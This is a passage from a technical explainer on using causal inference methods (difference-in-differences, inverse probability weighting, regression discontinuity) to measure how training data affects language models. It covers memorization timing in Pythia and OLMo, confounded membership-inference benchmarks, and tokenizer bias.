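The first term is the batch's recorded average. Nobody observes the second, but we can split it into the batch's starting point without training and its later change without training:

E[Y_c(∞) | G = g] = E[Y_b(∞) | G = g] + E[Y_c(∞) − Y_b(∞) | G = g]

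Two assumptions replace these two parts with recorded quantities. The no-anticipation assumption is that training on a text has no effect before it happens:

E[Y_b(∞) | G = g] = E[Y_b(g) | G = g]

The right side is the batch's recorded score at checkpoint b, or −3.00. The parallel trends assumption is that, without training, the batch's average would have changed by as much as the held-out average did:

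E[Y_c(∞) − Y_b(∞) | G = g] = E[Y_c(∞) − Y_b(∞) | G = ∞]

The right side is the recorded change in the held-out texts, or 0.20. Adding the two gives −2.80 for the missing outcome. Substituting them into the definition of the effect gives

E[Y_c(g) − Y_b(g) | G = g] − E[Y_c(∞) − Y_b(∞) | G = ∞]

Every term now comes from recorded data. The estimator replaces each expected value with a sample average, which gives 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

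The no-anticipation assumption can fail in studies of people, who may change their behavior when they hear that a program is coming. It is very safe in a training run whose data order is fixed in advance, because a checkpoint cannot depend on text that the training program has not yet used.

The result therefore depends mainly on parallel trends. Suppose the batch contains a lot of computer code, and the model is improving faster on code than on other text during this period. The batch might then have improved by 0.30 without training, and the true effect would be 0.10. If it would have improved by 0.40, the true effect would be zero, and if by only 0.10, the effect would be 0.30. The recorded scores are the same in all three cases.

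As with ignorability, data can cast doubt on the parallel trends assumption but cannot prove it. If the two groups' scores were already diverging at the checkpoints before step g, the assumption would be hard to believe.

Parallel trends is a weaker assumption than the one the simple difference requires. If both groups are random draws from one distribution, their average scores would follow the same path without training, so their trends would be parallel. But trends can also be parallel when one group is harder than the other throughout.

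Trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. If every token had its group's average log-probability, the held-out tokens would rise from a probability of 5.5% to 6.7%. Adding the same 1.2 percentage points to the batch's initial 5.0% gives a counterfactual probability of 6.2%, or a log-probability of about −2.78, so the estimated effect is 0.18 instead of 0.20. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows when the groups start further apart or change more. Researchers who use this method have to choose the scale on which they assume the trends are parallel, and they can't determine the right one from the data after step g.

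### Why the second subtraction reduces noise

Subtracting each text's earlier score also removes most of the variation between easy and hard texts. If every score has variance σ², and the groups contain n₁ trained and n₀ held-out texts, the two estimators have these variances:

- Difference estimator: σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)
- Difference-in-differences: 2σ²(1 − ρ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here ρ is the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints, assumed for simplicity to be the same in both groups. Difference-in-differences has the lower variance whenever ρ is above 0.5. Lesci and colleagues expect ρ to be that high because a text's vocabulary and grammar make it easy or hard at both checkpoints.

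Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, with 100 trained and 2,000 held-out texts. The difference estimator then has a standard error of about 0.051. If ρ is 0.99, the standard error of difference-in-differences is about 0.007. An effect of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from noise with the first estimator but easy to detect with the second.

Economists originally designed the method for one treated group and two points in time. In a training run, each batch is a new treated group, and comparing it with a batch the model trained on earlier could bias the estimate. If the model was forgetting the earlier batch and that batch's score fell by 0.10 relative to the general trend, the new batch's gain would look 0.10 too large. Lesci and colleagues avoid this by using a version of the method that the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021, and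 by comparing every batch with texts the model never trained on.

### Measuring the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the models trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. They analyzed six of the eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. They left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order.

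Each unit is a sequence of 2,049 tokens, which may contain several documents. Because the developers saved checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, Lesci and colleagues treated all sequences used between two checkpoints as one group. They drew 10 batches at random from each group and 10 sequences from each batch. This gave 14,300 sequences across 143 groups, and they added 2,000 held-out sequences.

The version of the Pile without near-duplicates has only 207 billion tokens, so the models began a second pass through it after about 95,000 of their 143,000 steps. The main analysis stops there because the documents repeat after that point, and it uses 96 checkpoints, including the one from before training. The researchers ran their experiments on a server with one GPU, whereas Feldman and Zhang had to train thousands of models to estimate effects on single images.

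The result for each model is a table, which Lesci and colleagues call a memorization profile, with a row for each group of texts and a column for each checkpoint. The 95 groups in the first pass give 4,560 estimates at or after the time the model trained on the group. With so many estimates, some would look significant by chance, so the researchers used confidence intervals that account for all of them at once.

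At the first checkpoint after the model trained on a text, the effect was stronger if the text came early in the run. It roughly followed the learning rate, which rose briefly at the start and then fell along a cosine curve. As training continued, the average effect faded, then leveled off after about 25,000 steps. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model showed no lasting effect.

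By the end of the first pass, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns. A high learning rate makes each update larger, so a text changes the model more, but the next updates overwrite more of what the model learned from it. Later in training, updates are smaller, so the model learns less from each text and forgets less.

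The method can't establish that explanation. Shuffling makes the groups comparable, so a difference between early and late groups is probably due to timing rather than the kinds of text they contain. But the learning rate changed along with everything else about the model as training progressed. Separating their effects would require runs with different learning rate schedules.

The profiles of different models had similar shapes. The profile of the 410-million-parameter model, for example, predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model well. The two smallest models were less useful for prediction, possibly because their training was unstable. A developer might therefore use a small model to forecast which parts of a long run a large model will retain best. Because the comparison measures correlation, it supports forecasts of the pattern more than forecasts of the size of the effects.

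### How the measurements limit the results

Grouping texts by 1,000 steps makes the immediate effects look too small, because the effect of a text from the first batch of a group has almost 1,000 steps to fade before the next checkpoint, while the effect of a text from the last batch has none. Each estimate is also an average for a group of about a million sequences, based on a sample of only 100.

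A group without a significant effect may still have a small one. Whether an effect is detected also depends on the outcome measured. When Lesci and colleagues used accuracy instead of log-probability, they could no longer detect most of the immediate effects in the 410-million-parameter model.

The control group is a more serious concern. Pythia has no official held-out set, so Lesci and colleagues used the Pile's validation set, after confirming with the developers that no model had trained on it. The developers had removed near-duplicates from the training data but not from this set. Some held-out texts may therefore have near-copies in the training data, and their scores would jump when the model trained on those copies. If this happened to 5% of the held-out texts between two checkpoints and raised their scores by 0.4 per token, the held-out average would rise by an extra 0.02, and the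 estimated effect would be 0.02 too low.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing trained batches with control batches that the model has not yet reached. Both come from the same shuffled data, so any difference between the groups before training is due to chance. But the controls run out toward the end of the pass, when researchers want to know what the model has retained.

### Why an earlier analysis found no effect of order

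Biderman and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about the same models. Several of them had expected the models to memorize texts more if they came later in training. To check, they prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and tested whether the models reproduced the next 32. They then counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512.

If memorized sequences are scattered through the run at a constant rate, the number in each batch should follow a Poisson distribution. If the average were 2 per batch, about 14% of batches would contain none, 27% one and 27% two. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter models fit such a distribution very closely. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, and that developers cannot prevent sensitive texts from being memorized simply by placing them at the beginning or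 end of training. Lesci and colleagues, however, recommend placing such texts early. They suspect that the two studies disagree because they measured different outcomes and used different statistical methods.

The statistical method could easily have missed a moderate trend. Biderman and colleagues judged the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the counts by size before comparing them with the expected distribution. Sorting discards the order of the batches. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 1.8 at the start of the run to 2.2 at the end, an increase of 22%. The variance of the counts would be 2.013 instead of the 2 expected under a constant rate, and the plot would look almost the same.

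The choice of outcome probably matters even more. A model can complete many sequences for reasons other than having trained on them at a particular step. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found evidence of this in Pythia. They sampled sequences from a published list of those that the models can complete, excluding code and simple repetition. Half of the sample had occurred more than five times in the training data, and half five times or fewer. They compared these with sequences that appeared about as often in the training data but that the fully trained models could not complete.

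In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the frequent sequences separated from the loss on the comparison groups by step 256, and the loss on the rare sequences did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences. But if memorized sequences are spread evenly over the run, as Biderman and colleagues found, only about 7% of them come from the first 10,000 steps. The model could therefore probably predict most of them well before it reached their place in the data, either because it had trained on other copies or because they were easy. Counting memorized sequences would then show little effect of order even if order greatly changed the texts' causal effects. Each of the four groups had only 32 sequences, so the exact figures are uncertain.

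Exact completion is also a fragile outcome, because one changed token out of 32 is enough to make a memorized sequence no longer count as memorized. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the completions on the published list, even though only a small fraction of tokens differed. Small numerical differences between computers probably caused the mismatches.

### Using the shuffle itself as the experiment

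Researchers can also test for an effect of order without any held-out texts. If a developer shuffled the data, a text's position is unrelated to how easy it is. A correlation between position and final score, beyond what chance would produce, must therefore come from training. Because the model trained on all the texts, this test measures only the effect of when it trained on each one.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this reasoning to let the developer of an open model prove that someone else's product was derived from it. The developer tests whether the product gives higher probabilities to texts that came later in the developer's training run. A model with a different origin would show no such pattern, because the developer's shuffle could not have affected it.

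They found the pattern in Pythia and in three generations of OLMo, using up to a million sequences of 64 tokens from each training set. The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in scores, which is too little to detect in a small sample, but with a million sequences it is about ten standard errors from zero. As a check, they tested the order used for one 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on its counterpart, which had trained in a different order on the version of the Pile that includes duplicates. The correlation was close to zero.

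This is strong evidence that Pythia retained later texts better, because it does not depend on parallel trends or on the Pile's validation set. It also shows that effects can last longer than Lesci and colleagues could detect with 100 sequences per group. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, yet its scores still reflected the order of that first pass.

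The test may also explain why the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did not fit its documentation. Its scores matched the order of the Pile with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded that the developers had probably trained it on that version, although the model was named and documented as trained on the deduplicated version.

The lead developer of Pythia now accepts that order matters. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that the work by Lesci and Kuditipudi confirmed the hypothesis that the first analysis had failed to support. They add that recency is not the whole explanation, citing evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training.

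### A randomized test of the same logic

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes a randomized experiment. The experimenters paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert into a late stage of OLMo 2's training. They held out the other. For each document, they subtracted its score in AI2's released model from its score in the model they had trained. They then subtracted the held-out document's difference from the inserted document's difference. The two models take the place of the checkpoints before and after training, and the coin flips ensure that, on average, the two documents' scores would have changed equally if neither document had been inserted.

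Across 4,832 pairs of documents that OLMo 2 had not seen before, one exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token, equivalent to raising each token's probability by about 2.2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

The experimenters also repeated the measurement at checkpoints throughout the run. At the last checkpoint before insertion, the estimated effect was within 0.0011 of zero, as it should be if the comparison is fair. What happened afterwards depended on when they had inserted the document:

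| Time of insertion | Effect per token at first checkpoint afterwards | Share remaining at the end | Approximate effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The early documents had a much larger immediate effect than the late ones, but the model also forgot much more of it. This supports what Lesci and colleagues found in Pythia. The two differences almost canceled out, so early and late documents had nearly the same effect by the end of the run. Someone who measured only the final model might have concluded that it had forgotten nothing.

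Pythia's most recent texts, by contrast, had the largest remaining effects. One possible reason is the learning rate, which fell to zero in this stage of OLMo 2's training, so the last documents could hardly change the model. Lesci and colleagues measured Pythia at step 95,000 of 143,000, when the learning rate was still about a quarter of the way from its lowest value to its peak. The most recent texts had therefore changed the model substantially, and their effects had had little time to fade. In Hubble's randomized experiment, texts placed late also left the strongest traces. Placing sensitive texts early is reasonable advice for runs like those, but a developer whose learning rate falls to zero may gain little from it.

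The same experiment shows how badly parallel trends can fail when the groups contain different kinds of text. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers on the website arXiv, and training on them improved the model's predictions of other arXiv papers too. Papers from arXiv that were held out of training gained 0.0421 per token, while held-out posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange gained 0.0066. The effect of inserting an arXiv paper, measured against a held-out arXiv paper, was 0.0232. Measured against a held-out StackExchange post, it would have appeared more than twice as large, about 0.059, because the subtraction would have left in most of the improvement that held-out arXiv papers also showed.

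Differences between sources can also hide an effect. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses Pythia's training and held-out texts as treatment and control groups to study upweighting, or training on some documents more often than others. In a lawsuit against Microsoft, *The New York Times* alleged that developers had upweighted its articles. In the paper's regression on documents repeated up to three times, upweighting made no substantial difference to memorization.

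This conclusion depends on the repeated documents being comparable to the others, which is doubtful because the Pile repeats whole sources rather than randomly chosen documents. In the randomized OLMo 2 experiment, the effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 per token for one copy to 0.0802 for four and 0.7258 for 32. Two or three copies would therefore add only a few hundredths per token, and ordinary differences between sources could easily hide an effect of that size.

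## What if the trained and untrained texts differ from the start?

Most companies that release language models publish neither the order of their training data nor a held-out set from the same sources. To test whether membership inference works on such a model, researchers have to assemble the two groups themselves. The members are usually texts old enough to have been in the training data, and the non-members are texts published after the developer stopped collecting data. The groups then differ in age as well as in training, and therefore also in topic, vocabulary and formatting. This is an example of confounding, where the treated and control groups differ in some way besides the treatment, and that difference also affects the outcome. If the model gives the older texts higher probabilities, it may have memorized them, or older topics may just be easier to predict.

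### Tests that detected the date

Two datasets from 2023, WikiMIA and BookMIA, became common tests of membership inference. WikiMIA's members are excerpts from Wikipedia articles on events before 2017, and its non-members come from articles on events in 2023 or later. BookMIA's non-members are excerpts from books first published in 2023 or later. Early attacks reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA and 0.88 on BookMIA (0.5 is chance).

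Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on the Pythia models, for which the Pile provides comparable training and test texts. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. They then kept the Wikipedia members, all written before March 2020, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onward. The best AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model and the members were the same, so the increase came entirely from the new non-members.

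Two teams then showed that a language model was hardly needed to separate members from non-members. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to do this using only the number of times each word appears in a text. The classifier did not use a language model, so it could not have detected memorization. Its AUC was still 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, higher than those of the early attacks. On WikiMIA, the most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023.

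In the same week, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) published *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, which covers eight datasets. The table gives the percentage of members that each method found while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members (5% for WikiMIA):

| Dataset | Best published attack | Method that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8 | 55.1 |
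| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 2.5 | 8.9 |

The Gutenberg result is surprising because the dataset was designed to prevent this problem. It used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members were equally old. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the front of its books before putting the non-members online. For example, a link that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, their classifier's AUC fell from nearly 1 to 0.89, which is still very high.

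These results don't prove that the attacks relied on the same clues as the classifiers. The ending of a link, for example, may have little effect on an attack that uses the model's loss. But if the groups are this easy to tell apart without a model, a high AUC is not evidence of memorization.

Cleaning the data can also introduce a difference. Duan and colleagues worried that many non-members shared long phrases with the training data, so in one analysis they kept only the non-members with little overlap. On medical papers, this raised the AUC of an attack based on loss alone from 0.51 to 0.78. Meeus and colleagues also got 0.78 on the filtered papers using their word counts. The filter had removed typical papers from the non-members but not from the members. Duan and colleagues had warned of this kind of effect and advised against using the filter to build benchmarks.

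### What later benchmarks found

Researchers have known about the flaw since 2024, but they still use datasets that have it. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recent text and image benchmarks without using a model and found severe differences between the trained and untrained groups in most of them. LAION-MI was the main exception, even though Das and colleagues had beaten the published attack on it. Both findings can hold because groups can be similar on average and still differ in a few unusual members, such as captions containing Russian letters. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses a newer dataset that pairs versions of the same Wikipedia article from before and after the cutoff, but it also uses BookMIA. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (November 2026), a review, again found that such datasets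 recur.

Pairing versions of an article keeps the topic constant, but if the two versions are near-copies, the comparison will understate the effect of training.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built the most careful benchmark so far. They used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and first removed non-members that shared too much text with those data. They then chose members to match the remaining non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. This avoids the problem with the filtered medical papers, though the results apply only to the kinds of text that survived the selection. A word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on the matched groups, which is chance level, as expected when the groups are well matched in vocabulary.

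With that difference removed, two of the 18 attacks tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One of them, which is also among the simplest, divides a text's loss by its size after ordinary file compression. Its AUC was 0.59 on pretraining texts but 0.78 on texts from the next stage of training, mostly because math problems were much easier to detect than other texts. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUCs of some attacks changed by up to 0.42, so a difference between the groups can matter more than the choice of attack.

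The coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2 described in the last section sets a useful standard for single documents. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, attacks that used only the trained model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparing that model with an otherwise identical one that had not trained on the inserted documents raised the AUC to 0.767, but the comparison still identified only 3.8% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%. But evidence accumulates quickly over a collection. With 13 matched pairs of documents, a test at the 5% level would detect training 80% of the time.

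### Many runs, one run or none

Even and colleagues sort evaluations of membership inference by how many models the evaluator trains:

| Setting | How texts enter the training data | Sources of error besides chance |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs | A coin flip for each text, with a separate model for each | None |
| One run | A coin flip for each text, with one model for all of them | Interference |
| No runs | The developer chose the texts before the evaluation began | Interference and confounding |

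An evaluator who uses one or more training runs conducts a randomized trial, while an evaluator who uses none has an observational study, like a doctor who compares patients who chose to take a drug with patients who did not. WikiMIA and its successors are observational.

The usual measures of an attack's success have causal counterparts. The ordinary AUC compares members' scores with those of whatever non-members the evaluator found, while the causal AUC compares them with the scores that texts of the same kind would have had without training. The two are equal in a randomized trial. In the no-run setting they can differ greatly, because the non-members' scores are a poor substitute for the members' missing outcomes.

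### Giving each non-member the right weight

Suppose an evaluator has found many non-members, most of them unlike the members but some very similar. It would make sense to count the similar ones more heavily. Inverse probability weighting calculates how much more. If p is the chance that a text of a given kind in the evaluation data is a member, each non-member of that kind receives the weight

p/(1 − p)

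This weight works because a kind with N texts has about Np members and N(1 − p) non-members. Weighting each non-member by p/(1 − p) brings their total to about Np, so every kind of text is then as common among the non-members as among the members.

The calculation can be done by hand for the eight easy and hard texts in the earlier example, where the developer trained on three of the four easy texts and one of the four hard ones:

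| Untrained texts | p | Weight of each | Total weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One easy | 3/4 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Three hard | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | −4 |

The weighted mean is (3 × −2 + 1 × −4)/4, or −2.5, which is what the trained texts would have averaged without training. They actually averaged −1.875, so the estimated ATT is 0.625, compared with a raw difference of 1.625.

The same weights correct the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen trained text outscores a randomly chosen untrained one. With equal weights, the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. When the easy untrained text counts for three quarters of the comparison group, it falls to 0.81, which is the causal AUC.

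Estimating the ATE instead requires weighting both groups to resemble the whole collection. Each trained text gets the weight 1/p and each untrained text gets 1/(1 − p). The weighted means are −2.25 and −3, so the difference is 0.75, as in the earlier calculation.

In real data p is unknown, so Even and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that predicts membership from the text alone, the same kind that Meeus and colleagues used to expose the problem. A classifier that can tell the groups apart also shows which non-members most resemble members. It has to be trained on texts other than the ones being weighted, or its estimates may reflect chance features of those texts rather than real differences between the groups.

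The evaluator can also predict the missing outcome by fitting a model of how non-members' scores depend on their characteristics, then using it to estimate what each member would have scored without training. In the example, the predictions are −2 for easy texts and −4 for hard ones, which again average −2.5 over the trained texts. A third estimator combines the weights with the predictions. Statisticians call it doubly robust because, given enough data, it is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. It still requires comparable non-members and a record of every characteristic that matters.

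### How well the weights worked

Even and colleagues tested the correction in cases where they also had a comparable group to check the result against. In a simulation with a linear regression model, the correct AUC was 0.561, but using non-members from a shifted distribution raised it to 0.669. Weighting with the true values of p brought it back to 0.562. Weighting with estimated values, which real applications have to use, brought it to 0.595, removing about two thirds of the bias.

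In a second simulation, the training program added noise to guarantee differential privacy, which limits how successful any membership attack can be. The uncorrected evaluation measured attack success above that limit, so anyone who trusted it would have wrongly concluded that the program was leaking data. The corrected result was within the limit.

For a test on images, they trained a classifier on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 90% of the images were clean and 10% had added noise, and used non-members with the opposite proportions. The model had a higher loss on noisy images whether or not it had trained on them, so the attack looked better than it was. Weighting lowered the AUC from about 0.72 to 0.63, while non-members with the same mix as the training images gave 0.65. The paper's appendix reports 0.75 and 0.66 for the same experiment, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.65 is too small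 to rely on. With either set of figures, weighting removed most of the error.

The correction also reduces how much information the non-members provide. A clean image in this experiment has a 90% chance of being a member, so a clean non-member should get a weight of 9 and a noisy one 1/9. Among 1,000 non-members, the 100 clean images carry 90% of the total weight. The weighted group is only about as informative as 123 equally weighted images, according to a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

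The language model test used titles of White House press statements. Even and colleagues randomly split the Biden administration's titles in half and fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on one half. When the non-members were titles from Donald Trump's second term, the AUC was above 0.95. Weighting reduced it to about 0.6, close to the AUC when the non-members were the other half of the Biden titles.

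This is an impressive correction of a very large error, but it depends on a few titles. The two administrations write so differently that few Trump titles resemble Biden titles, and those few get most of the weight. Even and colleagues kept the estimated p between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight can exceed 99. Such a limit makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the bias.

They also applied the method to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using texts that earlier filtering had made easy to tell apart. Most of the apparent memorization disappeared on arXiv papers, medical papers and computer code. This agrees with the near-chance results of Duan and colleagues on unfiltered text, but here they had no comparable group to check the corrected figures against.

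### Differences that weights cannot fix

If a developer trained on every text in a collection dated before March 1, 2023, and on none dated later, overlap fails completely, and no set of weights can make the groups comparable in date. A text from February has p = 1, so a non-member from February would need a weight of 1/0, but no such non-member exists. Every available non-member has p = 0 and therefore a weight of zero.

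An evaluator can hide the failure by leaving the date out of the classifier. If the classifier uses only common words, some texts from April will look like texts from February, and p will take moderate values. But the date can still affect the score, and the evaluator is now assuming that two texts with similar words would have had the same average score without training, whatever their dates. That may be close to true for recipes, but it is probably false for news about a politician who took office in April, because the February texts helped the model learn about the previous officeholder.

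Problems can arise well before overlap fails completely. The error bound that Even and colleagues prove for the no-run setting has the same stability terms as the one for a single randomized run, plus a term for errors in the weights. Its limit on the chance error is also divided by η, the smallest probability that a text resembling the members is a non-member. If η is 0.01, dividing by it makes that limit 100 times as large.

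Weighting can't correct for differences that the classifier misses. Suppose the members are alphabetical lists of names, and the non-members are the same names in random order. A word-count classifier finds no difference, so p is 0.5 for every list and every weight is 1. A language model, however, predicts alphabetical lists far better, even if it has trained on none of them. The whole difference in scores would be bias, but the weighted estimate would count it as memorization. Meeus and colleagues therefore treat a classifier's AUC only as a lower limit on how different two groups are, so an AUC of 0.5 doesn't show that the groups are the same.

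A classifier can also rely on differences that barely affect the score. If it learns that ".htm" links appear only in members, its estimates of p will be close to 0 or 1 and the weights will become extreme, even though the ending of a link hardly affects how well a model predicts a whole book. The evaluator therefore wants a classifier that uses only the characteristics that affect the score, but can't determine from the data which ones those are.

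### Comparing units on either side of a cutoff

When a cutoff completely determines who receives a treatment, researchers can use regression discontinuity, a design that dates from 1960. For example, if families qualify for a welfare program when their income is below a limit, those just below it are probably very similar to those just above it. A sudden difference in their children's health at the limit is then good evidence that the program has an effect.

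Income is the running variable in this example, the quantity that decides who is treated. The main assumption, continuity, is that the average of each potential outcome changes smoothly with the running variable at the cutoff. Poorer families may have less healthy children, but without the program, average child health should not jump at exactly the income where eligibility ends. Continuity replaces the overlap that weighting requires, and it doesn't require listing all the ways rich and poor families differ.

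Filters for training data often have such cutoffs. One of OLMo 2's sources includes only web pages with a quality score of at least 0.01811. For their benchmark, Shi and colleagues took members from just above this cutoff and non-members from just below it, where the average score was 0.01809. The two groups therefore have nearly the same quality score, which was the only thing that determined whether a page was kept. Random samples of kept and rejected pages would have differed greatly in quality.

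### One more word in the vocabulary

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used a cutoff to study a different part of training. A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it. The model receives "hello" as one token if the vocabulary contains the word, but otherwise may receive "he" followed by "llo". The characters are the same, so a perfect model would give them the same probability either way. Lesci and colleagues asked how much the probability differs in real models.

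The unit here is a string of characters such as "hello", and the treatment is adding it to the vocabulary before training. The outcome is the log-probability that the trained model gives those characters, averaged over the contexts where they occur. Without the treatment, the probability of "hello" is the probability of "he" multiplied by the probability of "llo" after "he". Each model has only one vocabulary, so we observe one outcome for every string and the other is missing.

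Comparing all the strings in the vocabulary with all those outside it would be badly confounded, because tokenizers choose common strings. Byte-pair encoding, a popular method, starts with single characters. It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a collection of text, adds the combined string to the vocabulary, and replaces the pair with that string throughout the collection, until it has added K strings. Developers choose K in advance, often a round number like 32,000.

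Lesci and colleagues let the procedure run beyond K, which produced a ranking of the strings that would have come next. The string ranked 32,000 is in the vocabulary and the one ranked 32,001 is not, but they were almost equally frequent when the procedure reached them. The rank is the running variable, and the effect at the cutoff is

(mean outcome as the rank approaches K from inside the vocabulary) − (mean outcome as it approaches K from outside)

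One string on each side would give a very noisy estimate, so they used a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff and fitted the equation

Y = a + b·(rank − K) + ψ·A

Here A is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The slope b describes the gradual change in log-probability from common to rarer strings, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff.

Suppose the average log-probability falls by 0.1 for every 1,000 ranks, and inclusion in the vocabulary adds 3. If the window extends 2,500 ranks in each direction, the average ranks of the two groups are 2,500 apart. Their average log-probabilities then differ by 3.25, of which 0.25 comes from the slope. The regression subtracts the 0.25 and recovers the jump of 3.

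In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside it. Inclusion in the vocabulary therefore raised the log-probability by 2.88, making a string's characters more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. It was similar in a model with 340 million parameters, so the effect may not keep shrinking as models grow.

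The effect also changed during training. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, 1 in 32,000, so a string's log-probability is about 10.4 lower if it needs two tokens instead of one. The effect dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps, then slowly grew again. This growth is unexpected, because the effect would approach zero as a model approached perfection. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, perhaps because strings near that cutoff are more common, so training includes more examples of predicting them in pieces.

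The continuity assumption is easy to believe here because the developer chose K before training, a string cannot affect its own rank, and nothing else important happens at rank 32,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the regression. A narrow window contains few strings, while a wide one depends more on the assumption that the trend is a straight line. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 strings but stabilized with at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff, and curved trends gave similar but noisier estimates. These results are strong evidence of an effect in small English-language models.

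Regression discontinuity estimates a local effect, which applies to units near the cutoff. The trend was nearly flat on both sides of rank 32,000, which suggests that the effect is similar some distance away. But the most common words are very far from the cutoff, so this result alone is weak evidence about the effect of removing "the" from the vocabulary.

The method also saved a great deal of training, because it estimates the average effect within a single model. Measuring the effect for each string directly would have required training another model with that string removed from the vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues still had to train their own models, because developers rarely publish the ranking beyond the cutoff.

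### Can a training cutoff date serve the same purpose?

The date on which data collection ended looks like a natural cutoff, with publication date as the running variable. Meeus and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data include arXiv papers up to the end of February 2023. They compared papers from February with those from March. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.534 on these papers, down from 0.69 on an earlier collection spanning many years. Membership attacks on the new groups did little better than chance.

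Das and colleagues examined the same two months and still found some differences. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and the second term comes from the template for a computer vision conference whose submission deadline was March 8. They identified 2.7% of the February papers by looking for a few distinctive words, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best membership attack identified 2.5%. Both figures are low, so the groups were much more alike than in WikiMIA, but the attack still did no better than a method that ignored the model.

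Both of those events happened more than a week after the cutoff. Comparing the last week of February with the first week of March would avoid them, but it would use only about a quarter of the papers. That matters when the effect is as small as the 0.022 per token in the OLMo 2 experiment. If papers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, comparing 10,000 papers from each month gives a standard error of about 0.007, about a third of the effect. With 2,500 papers in each group, the standard error is 0.014, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. A shift in topics that changed the average score by 0.02 could hide the effect or roughly double it.

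Fitting a trend over the days on each side, as Lesci and colleagues did with ranks, would remove a steady drift in topics but not a sudden change at the cutoff. Researchers can look for a sudden change by scoring the same papers with a similar model whose training data ends some months earlier. That model trained on neither group, so any jump in its scores at March 1 must have a cause other than training. They can also test the original model at an invented cutoff, such as February 15, where there should be no jump because it trained on papers from both sides.

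The researcher also needs the true cutoff date. Developers may announce only an approximate month, and a model may be released long after data collection ends. Even with an exact date, the training data may include only some of the texts published just before it. If the model trained on half of them, the jump in average score would be about half the effect of training. To recover the full effect, the researcher would have to divide the jump by the share of texts included, which is usually unknown for a closed model.

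The design works best for sources that publish a lot at a steady pace. ArXiv receives more than 10,000 papers a month, and large news sites publish at a similar rate, but there may be too few crime novels published within a few weeks of any date. The estimate also applies only to texts published near the cutoff. A paper posted two days before the cutoff has had little chance to be quoted on other websites, so its contents probably appeared only once in the training data. A famous paper from 2017 may have appeared there in thousands of places, and the jump at the cutoff can't be used to estimate how much of that paper the model memorized.

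## How are effects on a model's general behavior estimated?

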